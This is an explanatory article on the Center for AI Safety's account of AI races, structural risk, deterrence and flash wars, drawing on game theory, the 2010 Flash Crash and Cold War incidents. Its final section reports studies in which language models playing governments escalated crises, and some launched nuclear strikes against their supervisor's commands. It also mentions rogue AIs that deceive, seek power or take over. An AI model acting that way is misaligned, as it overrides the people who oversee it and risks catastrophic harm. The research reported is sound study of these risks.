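# The Center for AI Safety on competition, natural selection and deterrence

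## The Center for AI Safety and its main writings on competition

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a nonprofit in San Francisco that studies the dangers of artificial intelligence and trains people to work on them. Since 2023 its director, the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, and several co-authors have developed an account of how humans could lose control of their future without anyone intending it. In their account, competition among companies and among states pushes them to release AI systems before they are safe and to give those systems decisions that people used to make. Hendrycks also argues that natural selection will operate on AIs and favor traits that harm humans. In 2025 he and two co-authors added the claim that rival powers can deter each other from a bid for superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) by threatening to sabotage it. These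 ideas come from economics, evolutionary biology, accident research and nuclear strategy, and it is not obvious that they are consistent with one another.

### The organization

Hendrycks founded CAIS with Oliver Zhang in 2022. A year later, *Dan Hendrycks wants to save us from an AI catastrophe*, a Boston Globe profile (Scharfenberg, 2023), described him as a 27-year-old who had recently finished a doctorate at Berkeley and had attracted serious funding only in the previous few months. Machine-learning researchers already knew his technical work. According to the World Economic Forum's *Dan Hendrycks* page, he contributed GELU, a small mathematical function used in models such as GPT-3, and the benchmarks MMLU and MATH, which test language models' knowledge and mathematical problem-solving.

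The Center for AI Safety's *About us* page divides its activities into research, field-building and advocacy. Field-building consists of fellowships, courses, competitions and a computing cluster that supports about 20 research labs. Much of the research is technical, such as work on finding and removing dangerous behavior in AIs. Most of the writings on competition belong to what the center's *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI* page calls conceptual research, the less formalized side of the field, and rely on arguments and historical analogies rather than experiments.

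CAIS's advocacy has reached more people than its other work. In May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS now counts over 700 signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. These three were among the people leading the AI race, and Scharfenberg remarked at the time that the labs were forging ahead anyway. In much of its account of competition, CAIS tries to explain how people can sincerely warn about the race while continuing to take part in it. The organization also publishes a newsletter for readers without a technical background. The Center for AI Safety's *Archive* page shows the 86th issue in November 2026, with Hendrycks still among the authors.

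### Four works, 2023 to 2025

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) came first, in March 2023. Hendrycks wrote it for a wide audience, though he notes that most of his writing is for empirical AI researchers. He mainly argues that competition may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that selection would probably leave the most influential AIs with selfish traits. In his view, a few careful developers could not solve this problem by building safe AIs, because less scrupulous developers might outcompete them.

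Three months later, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) addressed the same general reader, using pictures and invented scenarios to make its argument. It traces possible catastrophes to four sources, including competition, which it describes in wording that has lasted: "competitive environments compel actors to deploy unsafe AIs or cede control to AIs." The selection argument reappears as part of the chapter on racing. The Center for AI Safety gave a still plainer version in its newsletter, which proposes democratic governance of AI as the remedy for a race that no single actor can easily stop.

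Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, followed in 2024, and CAIS runs a course of the same name. The book's chapter on catastrophic risks keeps the four categories from the 2023 overview, a survey for the public, and describes them in nearly the same words.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March, for people who make national security policy. In *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, the Center for AI Safety refers policy professionals to a longer "expert version". The paper claims that superintelligence is unavoidably a matter of national security and that states need deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Its form of deterrence is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a standoff in which states expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. Nonproliferation means keeping AI chips and dangerous systems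 away from terrorists and small pariah states. Competitiveness covers domestic chip manufacturing, military use of AI, laws for AI agents (systems that act on their own in pursuit of goals) and political stability during automation.

The Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) proposed remedies changed along with its readership. The 2023 overview recommends responding to the AI race with safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AIs. Two years later, Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary halt as implausible because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it. They also describe AI-enabled weapons as increasingly essential to a state's strength, whereas the 2023 overview had listed autonomous weapons among the hazards of racing. These positions need not be contradictory, since one can think a race dangerous and still advise a state on how to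 behave while it lasts, but it is useful to check the date of a CAIS recommendation.

### The four sources of risk

The 2023 overview sorts risks by what causes them, and the authors give each cause a label.

| Source of risk | Label | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | People set out to do harm with AI: bioterrorism, AI agents let loose on purpose, propaganda, censorship, surveillance |
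| AI race | Environmental or structural | Competition pushes companies and states toward autonomous weapons, cyberwarfare, mass automation of work and neglect of safety; selection among AIs works in the longer run |
| Organizational risks | Accidental | Complex systems and weak safety culture lead to accidents: leaked or stolen models, too little safety research, suppressed internal concerns |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | Humans fail to control the AI itself: it exploits a flawed objective, its goals drift, it seeks power, it deceives |

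These causes can combine. In one of the authors' examples, a corporate race leads a company to save money on information security, one of its AI systems leaks, and someone with harmful aims gets hold of it. That catastrophe could be classified under racing, organizational failure or malicious use. The categories work best as the authors present them, as a list of places to intervene. They would be a poor basis for estimating how much of the total danger comes from competition.

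Hendrycks and his co-authors cite an older scheme for their labels. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) classified dangerous AIs by when they became dangerous (before or after deployment) and why (on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or independently, by changing themselves), which gives eight categories. Three of his causes match the CAIS labels well enough. "Environment" does not, since his examples are an AI extracted from an extraterrestrial signal and a cosmic ray that flips a bit in a computer's memory, and he does not mention competing firms there. Hendrycks and his co-authors kept the word but gave it a new meaning, which resembles an idea that two political scientists had published in 2019.

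### Structural risk and disempowerment

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to dividing AI dangers into misuse and accidents. They argued that analysts who do this look only at the last step before the harm, when a person abuses the technology or a system fails. They wanted attention to the situation that made the harm likely. To tell when the situation matters more, they imagine one agent behaving better. A more cautious engineer may prevent an accident, and stopping a criminal prevents the crime. In many situations, though, one agent's better behavior would hardly change the level of risk, and there it makes more sense to ask what made the harm likely than what triggered it.

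Their most detailed example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit, and having more or better engineers would not have removed that pressure.

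AI can also affect its surroundings, even without malfunctioning or being misused. If it made missiles and submarines easier to track, states might doubt that their nuclear forces could survive a first strike, and even a defensively minded government would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis.

Structural risk comes from the incentives and environment in which actors make decisions, rather than from one actor's malice or one system's fault. The essay *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* credits Zwetsloot and Dafoe with introducing the idea, and adds that the category has vague boundaries if it means risks in which structural causes are especially important. The Uber crash, for example, fits organizational risks in the CAIS scheme about as well as it fits the AI race. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside do not cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe, but their chapter on racing describes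 the same kind of cause, a pressure that drives people to deploy AIs unsafely even though this is in no one's interest.

The most important outcome in the account is disempowerment, the sudden or gradual loss of humans' effective ability to steer their institutions and their future. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes two ways this could happen. AIs that seek power may take it from humans, or a military or corporate race may rush humans into giving AIs more and more power to make decisions. The overview calls a risk existential if humanity could not recover from the catastrophe, so irreversible disempowerment would qualify even if everyone survived.

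In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang apply three of the earlier labels only to loss of control. The loss is structural if society gradually becomes unable to do without automated systems, intentional if someone unleashes an AI to do harm, and accidental if AIs that carry out AI research improve their successors faster than anyone can keep them in check. "Accident" therefore refers here to a runaway research process, whereas in the 2023 paper it mostly meant leaks, thefts and failures of safety culture. The structural route has changed least. The paper describes it as a series of small decisions, each sensible by itself because it saves time or money, which together leave humans with a marginal role in their own economy.

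### Who is speaking, and for whom

Hendrycks is the only person who wrote or co-wrote all four works. He is the sole named author of the natural selection paper and the textbook. His co-authors on the 2023 overview, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, both gave CAIS as their affiliation. "The CAIS view" of competition is therefore largely Hendrycks's view, developed with a few colleagues.

*Superintelligence Strategy* is harder to attribute to CAIS because two of its co-authors, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data-annotation company Scale AI, held no post there. Yet CAIS lists the paper as its own research, and its sister organization for political advocacy, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, also treats it as CAIS research. In the Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*,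 which names all three authors, executive director Varun Krovi describes the paper as "a call to action" and urges policymakers to carry it out. It is fair to treat the proposals as ones that CAIS endorses, though not as the work of CAIS staff alone.

The authors also had ties to AI companies and to each other. *Dan Hendrycks appointed to advise Musk's xAI* (Peters and Roth, 2023) reported in July 2023 that Hendrycks would advise xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the chatbot Grok. By April 2025, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a contributor page of the Singapore Conference on AI, he held that role for a symbolic salary of $1 and no equity. Observer's *Meet the Researcher Elon Musk Pays $1 a Year to Safeguard A.I* (2025) adds that he began advising Scale AI in 2024 for $12 a year. He was therefore advising Wang's company when he and Wang published their paper. CAIS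 and Scale AI also jointly built a test of AI honesty, which CAIS announced in the same newsletter issue as the strategy. Schmidt's philanthropy had supported Hendrycks before they wrote together. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* lists Hendrycks as a 2023 fellow of its AI2050 program.

Hendrycks still held both advisory posts in October 2025. That month he, Schmidt and others published a paper that defines artificial general intelligence, and he, Wang and others published an index of how much remote work AIs can automate. By then Wang had left Scale AI for Meta, where he leads development of the company's AI models.

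These industry ties matter mainly for the competitiveness proposals, which would have a government adopt AI across its armed forces and economy. Firms that sell AI, or the data behind it, would stand to gain. Hendrycks's pay gives him almost no financial stake in that, although he may value the influence that comes with access to Musk or Wang more than the salary. He has also backed rules that most of the industry resisted. Observer reports that he helped craft SB 1047, a California bill on safety standards for advanced AI that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Hendrycks attributes its failure to pushback from Silicon Valley and says that Musk's was the only AI company to officially support it. This evidence does not show that company interests shaped the 2025 text, but readers may reasonably want independent support for its case for competitiveness. The racing and selection arguments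 raise less concern about a conflict of interest because Hendrycks published both before he took either advisory post.

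## Why rivals race when racing harms them all

Hendrycks and colleagues argue in the 2023 overview that if humanity suffers an existential catastrophe, the most likely reason is that rivals could not agree to end their AI races. They present this as their view and give no probabilities for it or for the other sources of risk, so the ranking is hard to check. They explain that sensible people would keep racing because each competitor does what serves it best given what the others are doing, even though all of them end up worse off. This is a collective action problem, which Hendrycks's textbook covers in its own chapter.

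Hendrycks begins that chapter with examples from outside AI. In one forest in Northern California, the trees average more than 350 feet. Height helps a tree only if it stands above its neighbors, and growing so tall uses up resources and puts the trunk at risk. If every tree were 200 feet shorter, each would get the same sunlight with far fewer resources and much less risk, but trees cannot agree to stay short. People who work long hours to compete for a few prestigious jobs have a similar problem, as do states that arm against each other. Hendrycks concludes that making every AI loyal and every human operator well-intentioned would not be enough, because the harm can come from how they interact.

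### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

The standard model of such a problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Police hold two suspects, Alice and Bob, in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight years. If both confess, each serves three. Confessing saves Alice one year if Bob stays silent and five if he confesses, so she is better off confessing in either case. The same is true for Bob, so both confess and serve three years, when they could have served one by staying silent. Neither can get a shorter sentence by changing only their own choice (game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium).

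*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses this game to represent how advocates of racing see the competition between states. The first number in each cell is A's payoff. Higher numbers are better, and only their ranking matters.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The other game is the assurance game, or stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. The payoffs below are from the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, with the choices renamed to fit a race.

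| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A does best to hold back if B holds back, and to race if B races. It is stable for both to hold back or for both to race, but both sides prefer holding back. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

The two games need different remedies. A prisoner's dilemma requires a change in the payoffs, usually by punishing those who race, because a state gains by racing even when it is certain that its rival will not. Hendrycks illustrates this with a criminal gang that punishes confession with the equivalent of three extra years in jail. Alice now prefers silence if Bob is silent (one year against three) but still prefers to confess if he confesses (six against eight), so the penalty has turned the game into a stag hunt.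 The penalty would have to exceed five years to make silence her better choice whatever Bob does. In a stag hunt, the players already want to cooperate and mainly need good reason to believe that the other side will too.

Repeating the game can also help, since a player can punish a betrayal in a later round. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, often won. But if both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the start. A similar problem could keep states from learning restraint through a long race to superintelligence, because if the winner gains lasting dominance, the loser will have no later round in which to retaliate.

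### Ten percent against ninety-nine

Hendrycks and colleagues say that a rational actor may accept an extreme risk to avoid a likely defeat. In their example, a military leader believes that making weapons more autonomous carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AIs, which could mean extinction, but that refraining carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war.

Whether this is right depends on how much worse the leader thinks extinction is than defeat. Suppose that automating removes the risk of defeat entirely, that refraining carries no risk of extinction, and that the leader minimizes expected loss. Let defeat be a loss of 1 and extinction a loss of *k*. Refraining then has an expected loss of 0.99 and automating an expected loss of 0.10*k*, so the leader automates if *k* is less than 9.9. Someone who thought extinction ten times as bad as losing a war would refrain,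 and ten times does not seem like much when extinction would include the leader's own nation. The paper's answer is that people at war often see the conflict as a fight for survival. For a leader who expects defeat to destroy the nation, *k* could be close to 1.

The example also relies on defeat being nearly certain. If the chance of losing the war were 50%, the leader would accept the risk only for *k* below 5.

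The rival can reason in the same way. If both automate and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one side loses control is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent, and neither has gained on the other. (If both sides' systems share the same flaws, the joint risk is between 10 and 19 percent.) A leader whose rival has already automated faces a 10 percent risk anyway, and automating too would add nine points. Suppose that doing so only restores even odds in the war. The expected loss is 0.10*k* + 0.9 × 0.99 from refraining and 0.19*k* + 0.81 × 0.5 from automating, so the leader automates if *k* is below 5.4. The example therefore works for leaders who regard defeat as nearly as bad as extinction, and less well for others.

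There is some historical evidence that leaders run such risks. The overview cites President Kennedy's reported estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. Hendrycks repeated the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a passage from it that recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

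### Which game an AI race resembles

A philosophy teacher's forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a condition for telling the two games apart. In its model, both sides get 0 if nobody builds superintelligence. If somebody does, the AI is misaligned (has goals its makers did not intend) with probability *p*, and both sides then get the catastrophic payoff *D*. If the AI is not misaligned, the winner gets *W* and the loser gets *L*. If both build, each has an even chance of winning.

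A side that builds while its rival pauses can expect (1 − *p*)*W* + *pD*. If this is above 0, building alone beats a mutual pause and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is below 0, the game is a stag hunt. The game changes from one to the other at *p* = *W* / (*W* + |*D*|). If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 50 percent. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent. The author notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both publicly put the danger at 10 percent or more.

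The formula does not contain *L*, so fear of the rival winning, however great, cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But it does raise the assurance each side needs before it will pause. Suppose *p* is 20 percent and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should pause when it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to pause. If losing is five times as bad, the threshold is 71 percent. Two states that would both prefer to stop could therefore easily end up racing because each fears the other winning.

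The argument depends heavily on the author's assumption that only the first superintelligence matters, so joining a race that a rival has already begun adds no danger. In the overview's example, by contrast, each side's system is a separate hazard, and a leader who thought extinction bad enough would refrain from automating even if a rival automated. In the comments, the author accepts that if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, a mutual pause would be the only equilibrium at high enough probabilities of catastrophe. A commenter objects that some leaders may hope superintelligence will save them from aging and death, and that winning could be worth so much to them that the switch would come only at a far higher probability.

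### A race between teams that choose how careful to be

Real developers decide how much safety to give up, as well as whether to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models that decision. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

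Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the runner-up trails the leader by a gap Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up can overtake by choosing a level just over Δ lower. It would then get about *s* − Δ instead of (1 − *e*)*s*, which is an improvement if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than Δ/*e* (or 1, if Δ/*e* is larger than that). A longer lead or less enmity between the teams lets the leader be more careful. Extra teams reduce safety because they shrink the expected gap between first and second place, which is *μ*/(*n* + 1).

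If no team knows any capability, even its own, the equilibrium safety level is *μ*/(*ne*), again with a maximum of 1. Setting *μ* = 1 and enmity at its maximum gives these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Knowing each other's capabilities increases the danger because a team that is slightly behind can see how much safety it must sacrifice to get ahead, and the leader has to respond. Lower enmity greatly reduces the danger. With two teams and an enmity of *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to zero when capabilities are unknown and to about 42 percent when they are public.

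The result about knowledge need not conflict with the remedy for a stag hunt, in which rivals need to know more about each other, because the two involve different information. Rivals are reassured to learn that another has stopped, but provoked to learn that it is a month behind. Ideally, an inspection scheme would show whether a rival has stopped without revealing how far along it is, though this may be hard to arrange. The teams in the model also cannot make agreements, so it describes what happens when coordination has already failed.

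Hendrycks uses a simpler model in the textbook, in which two competitors bid against each other with risk instead of money. Whoever accepts the higher chance of catastrophe wins the prize, unless the catastrophe happens. He reports that two equally informed competitors will accept up to a 33 percent risk if the catastrophe is as bad as the prize is good. An even chance at the prize stops being worth the danger at the same figure, since ½(1 − *p*) equals *p* at one third. As in the 10 percent example, the result depends on the assumed values. If catastrophe were nine times as bad as the prize is good, the break-even risk would be about 5 percent.

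### Whether racing serves even the winner

Advocates of a national race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) think that a country would gain by getting there first. By AGI, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mean AI that is at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They find four assumptions behind the case for racing:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever alone controls it will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate the world.
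- A nation's security therefore depends on who that is.
- Some rival is already racing or is likely to start.

Advocates also have more hopeful reasons. Building AGI sooner would bring cures and economic growth sooner. Safety researchers may need very capable AIs to study and to help with their work, so slowing AI development could slow safety research too. And if AIs begin to speed up AI research, a small lead could become a very large one. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose forecasts have reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington, argued that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* supports him on one point, that a leader far ahead of its rivals can be more cautious. But a country has to race to get that lead, and its rival will try to close the gap.

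In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions advocates use to justify a race to superintelligence are also reasons against it. If superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage, its rivals have a strong reason to attack before it is finished. A hurried project is more likely to lose control of what it builds. A government that won the race and kept control would hold enough power to threaten democracy at home. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt.

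Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion. They first grant all four assumptions and list five kinds of catastrophe that racing makes more likely, including takeover by misaligned AI, preventive war and a gradual transfer of power to AIs that each do what their users want. These dangers rest on different premises, so a skeptic who rejects one still has to address the others. They then question whether the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest, and point out that one country's decision to race affects whether its opponent does. They concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race.

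This concession makes China's behavior important. Rendall and colleagues argue that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd in a race for world dominance. But public behavior is weak evidence of a government's private plans, and the United States can look to Beijing as if it is racing. In 2024, a US congressional advisory commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The evidence counts against the claim that a race is already unavoidable without disproving it.

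Rendall and colleagues also doubt that Aschenbrenner's plan would work. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and then either accept American safety rules or see its regime fall without intolerable harm to the United States. The leading government would also have to want to use its lead to work on safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign of this in the Trump administration.

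The argument that racing is self-defeating is vulnerable because it depends heavily on the probability of losing control. If a government thinks that probability is 1 percent and catastrophe is only nine times as bad as victory is good, then by the forum post's formula it is back in a prisoner's dilemma. The case against racing would then have to rest on the dangers of war and domestic tyranny. These are serious, but governments have accepted them in earlier arms races.

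### The remedies in the 2023 overview

Hendrycks and colleagues propose safety regulation, among other measures, to reduce the risks from racing. Regulation would hold all developers to a common standard, so that a careful company would not lose business to a careless one. They want regulators to write the rules before a disaster, to be independent of the companies they oversee, and to favor firms with higher safety standards over those with better attorneys. Regulation suits a prisoner's dilemma inside one country because the government can punish those who cheat, whereas companies' own safety pledges have no such enforcement.

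The Center for AI Safety also wants humans to keep control of important decisions. In particular, it says nuclear-armed states should make clear that a person must always decide to launch a nuclear weapon. This would remove one route to a flash war, a war that automated systems start and escalate too fast for people to stop. However, competition also weakens human oversight, and the Center recognizes this when it calls for vigilance to maintain oversight under pressure. Oversight would probably need support from another remedy.

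International coordination could take the form of informal agreements, shared standards or treaties. Rendall and colleagues think agreements would work best with strong verification and enforcement, which would help in both games. If the AI race is a stag hunt, verification matters more than enforcement, and an agreement could hold without a world authority to punish violators. They are cautious about how long such an agreement would last. States might refuse the necessary monitoring, and better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware that inspectors could not track.

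The most ambitious proposal is public control of general-purpose AI. Nations would develop advanced AI together in a single project, as European states and their partners do particle physics at CERN. In terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, this would reduce the number of teams to one. Rendall and colleagues note that such plans face some of the same obstacles as earlier proposals for international control of atomic energy. They see more promise in joint safety research. They suggest that a state could begin alone by giving away whatever it learns about alignment, since no country benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. As a precedent, they cite the United States' decision during the Cold War to share information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that hinder unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon.

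## How automated weapons and command could start a flash war

In their 2023 overview, Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate a flash war with a short fictional story called "Automated Warfare". Nobody in the story wants a war, and the officials who make one possible understand the danger.

### From advice to automatic retaliation

In the story, military officials first use AIs as advisers. They supply intelligence about opponents' weapons and strategies and ask for the most promising plan. The AIs reliably reach better decisions than people, so officials give them more influence. Then a new technology makes attacks swifter and stealthier. Officials fear a surprise attack that would do decisive damage before they could respond, and since only AIs can react in time, they reluctantly give AIs more and more control over retaliation. They would prefer a world in which every country automated less,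 but they do not trust their adversaries to hold back. (This makes their situation a stag hunt.)

In this scenario, a single system falsely detects an attack and instantly retaliates. The other side's systems respond, and the exchange escalates. The people watching cannot find the cause because the AIs are opaque, and they understand how the conflict started only after it has ended.

The flash war scenario depends on militaries letting an automated command system decide whether to launch a counterattack, and so whether to fight at all. Automating weapons is a different kind of delegation, since a drone that picks its own targets does so within a battle that people have already chosen to fight. An army could use thousands of these drones and still leave every decision to attack another country to its generals.

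The scenario also requires both countries to have automated their retaliation. If only one had, a false alarm would still cause an unprovoked attack, but people in the other country would decide how to respond.

Removing those people makes rare errors matter much more. Suppose two rival systems each raise a serious false alarm once in 50 years on average. The chance of at least one false alarm in a decade is about 33 percent. If human operators catch nine out of ten, the chance that one gets through falls to about 4 percent. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The officials in the story trust the AIs because they usually decide well, but everyday performance is weak evidence of how a system will behave in a nuclear crisis, and there are too few nuclear crises to test it on.

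A country whose forces can survive a first strike has less reason to hurry, because it can check the warning and retaliate later. The pressure to automate is strongest where leaders doubt that their forces would survive. AI that tracks submarines, an example from Zwetsloot and Dafoe, could create that doubt.

### What stopped the Flash Crash

The overview's main precedent is the stock market crash of May 6, 2010. By its account, a feedback loop between trading algorithms amplified ordinary market fluctuations until a trillion dollars of stock value had vanished in minutes. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated and published their conclusions that September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

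They traced the crash to one large sale. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, a trader wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 stock index. The trader could have sold them as a block or managed the sale personally, but chose an algorithm that sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Such a rule is dangerous in a panic because heavy trading raises the volume, which makes the algorithm sell faster.

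FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. Over the same period, "fundamental" sellers, meaning investors reducing their holdings rather than trading in and out, sold a net 80,000 contracts, while fundamental buyers bought only about 50,000. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange, CME, paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover. The algorithm kept selling until 2:51 as prices rose. In slides from that May, SEC and CFTC (2010) also dated the rebound to the pause.

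Five seconds is too short for people to work out what has gone wrong. The pause apparently worked by giving buyers a moment to come back, even though the algorithm that had set off the crash was still running. An automated system can therefore include its own automatic safeguard. An advisory committee later concluded that the pause had worked well, but FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that its members thought five seconds might not be enough if major news broke.

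The New York Stock Exchange had its own mechanism for slowing trade when prices moved sharply, and no other exchange used it. Euromoney's *FX comment* describes the regulators' hypothesis that these slowdowns made the disruption worse, because much of the trading in the same stocks now took place elsewhere. In response, the SEC required all US exchanges to stop trading a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within the previous five, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

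War has no close equivalent to the CME's trading halt. The CME could stop every E-Mini trade because every trade went through it, and the SEC had authority over all the exchanges. No one has comparable control over two hostile states. A state that paused alone would be in the same position as the New York exchange, and its enemy might also use the pause to attack. Falling prices also attract bargain hunters, but nothing in a war reliably brings in someone who gains by reversing it. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that the market recovered quickly, whereas the victims of a flash war might not.

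States could still set up safeguards in advance, such as requiring a person to approve each escalation, keeping direct lines open between headquarters, or programming a delay into any automatic response. The Flash Crash supports the overview's claim that fast automated systems can amplify an error. It also suggests that the outcome depends heavily on whether there is a safeguard that works on all sides at once.

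### Petrov, MonsterMind and Libya

On September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defense forces, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the early-warning system reported that the United States had launched several nuclear missiles. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, protocol required the Soviet Union to respond to such a warning with a nuclear counterstrike. Petrov judged it a false alarm, and no counterstrike followed. The alarm turned out to be a rare technical malfunction. Hendrycks and colleagues add that if an AI had been in control, the alarm could have triggered a nuclear war.

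The incident is good evidence that warning systems fail and that people can catch the failure. It is weaker evidence of what would have happened if Petrov had trusted the warning. He would have passed it to his superiors, and other people would still have had to act before anything was launched. The overview calls a counterstrike the likely outcome, which assumes that those people would have followed protocol without checking.

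People can also escalate a crisis. The overview opens with a Soviet submarine during the Cuban Missile Crisis, whose captain and political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo. A third officer, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it. Petrov and Arkhipov each had time to think and enough standing to object. A rule that keeps a person "in the loop" gives that person little chance to do the same if they have only thirty seconds to approve a machine's recommendation.

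The overview cites MonsterMind as evidence that governments are already willing to automate retaliation. According to a 2014 leak, the US National Security Agency was developing this program to detect and block cyberattacks on American infrastructure without human involvement. Automatic counterattack was only a suggestion for the future. Blocking an attack is much less dangerous than answering it, so the example shows interest in automated defense and perhaps openness to automated retaliation. The worry about retaliation is still reasonable, because attackers can hide their identity online and a system that struck back automatically might hit an uninvolved country. Hendrycks and colleagues raise the same danger for human decision-makers.

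The Center for AI Safety's claim about Libya is disputed. It writes that fully autonomous drones were "likely" first used in battle there in March 2020, when a drone operating without human oversight "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating forces. The second quotation comes from a United Nations expert panel, which described a weapon programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. The weapon may have had this capability without using it in that attack, and "remotely engaged" does not establish whether a person chose the targets. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information often fails to establish how far people were involved in individual attacks.

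### Crises played by language models

Since 2023, researchers have tested what AIs would do in command by having language models play governments in simulated crises. In the earliest well-known study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had one model at a time play all eight invented nations over 14 simulated days. Each day, the nations chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. Each simulation started with an invasion, a cyberattack or a neutral scenario. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in ways that were hard to predict and tended to enter arms races. In rare cases, they used nuclear weapons.

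Those models are now old, but newer ones raise the same concern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 later models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which are trained to reason at length before answering. Some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not remove the danger.

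In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. In each of 329 turns, both sides chose actions from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding. When one side took a nuclear-level step, including a threat, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

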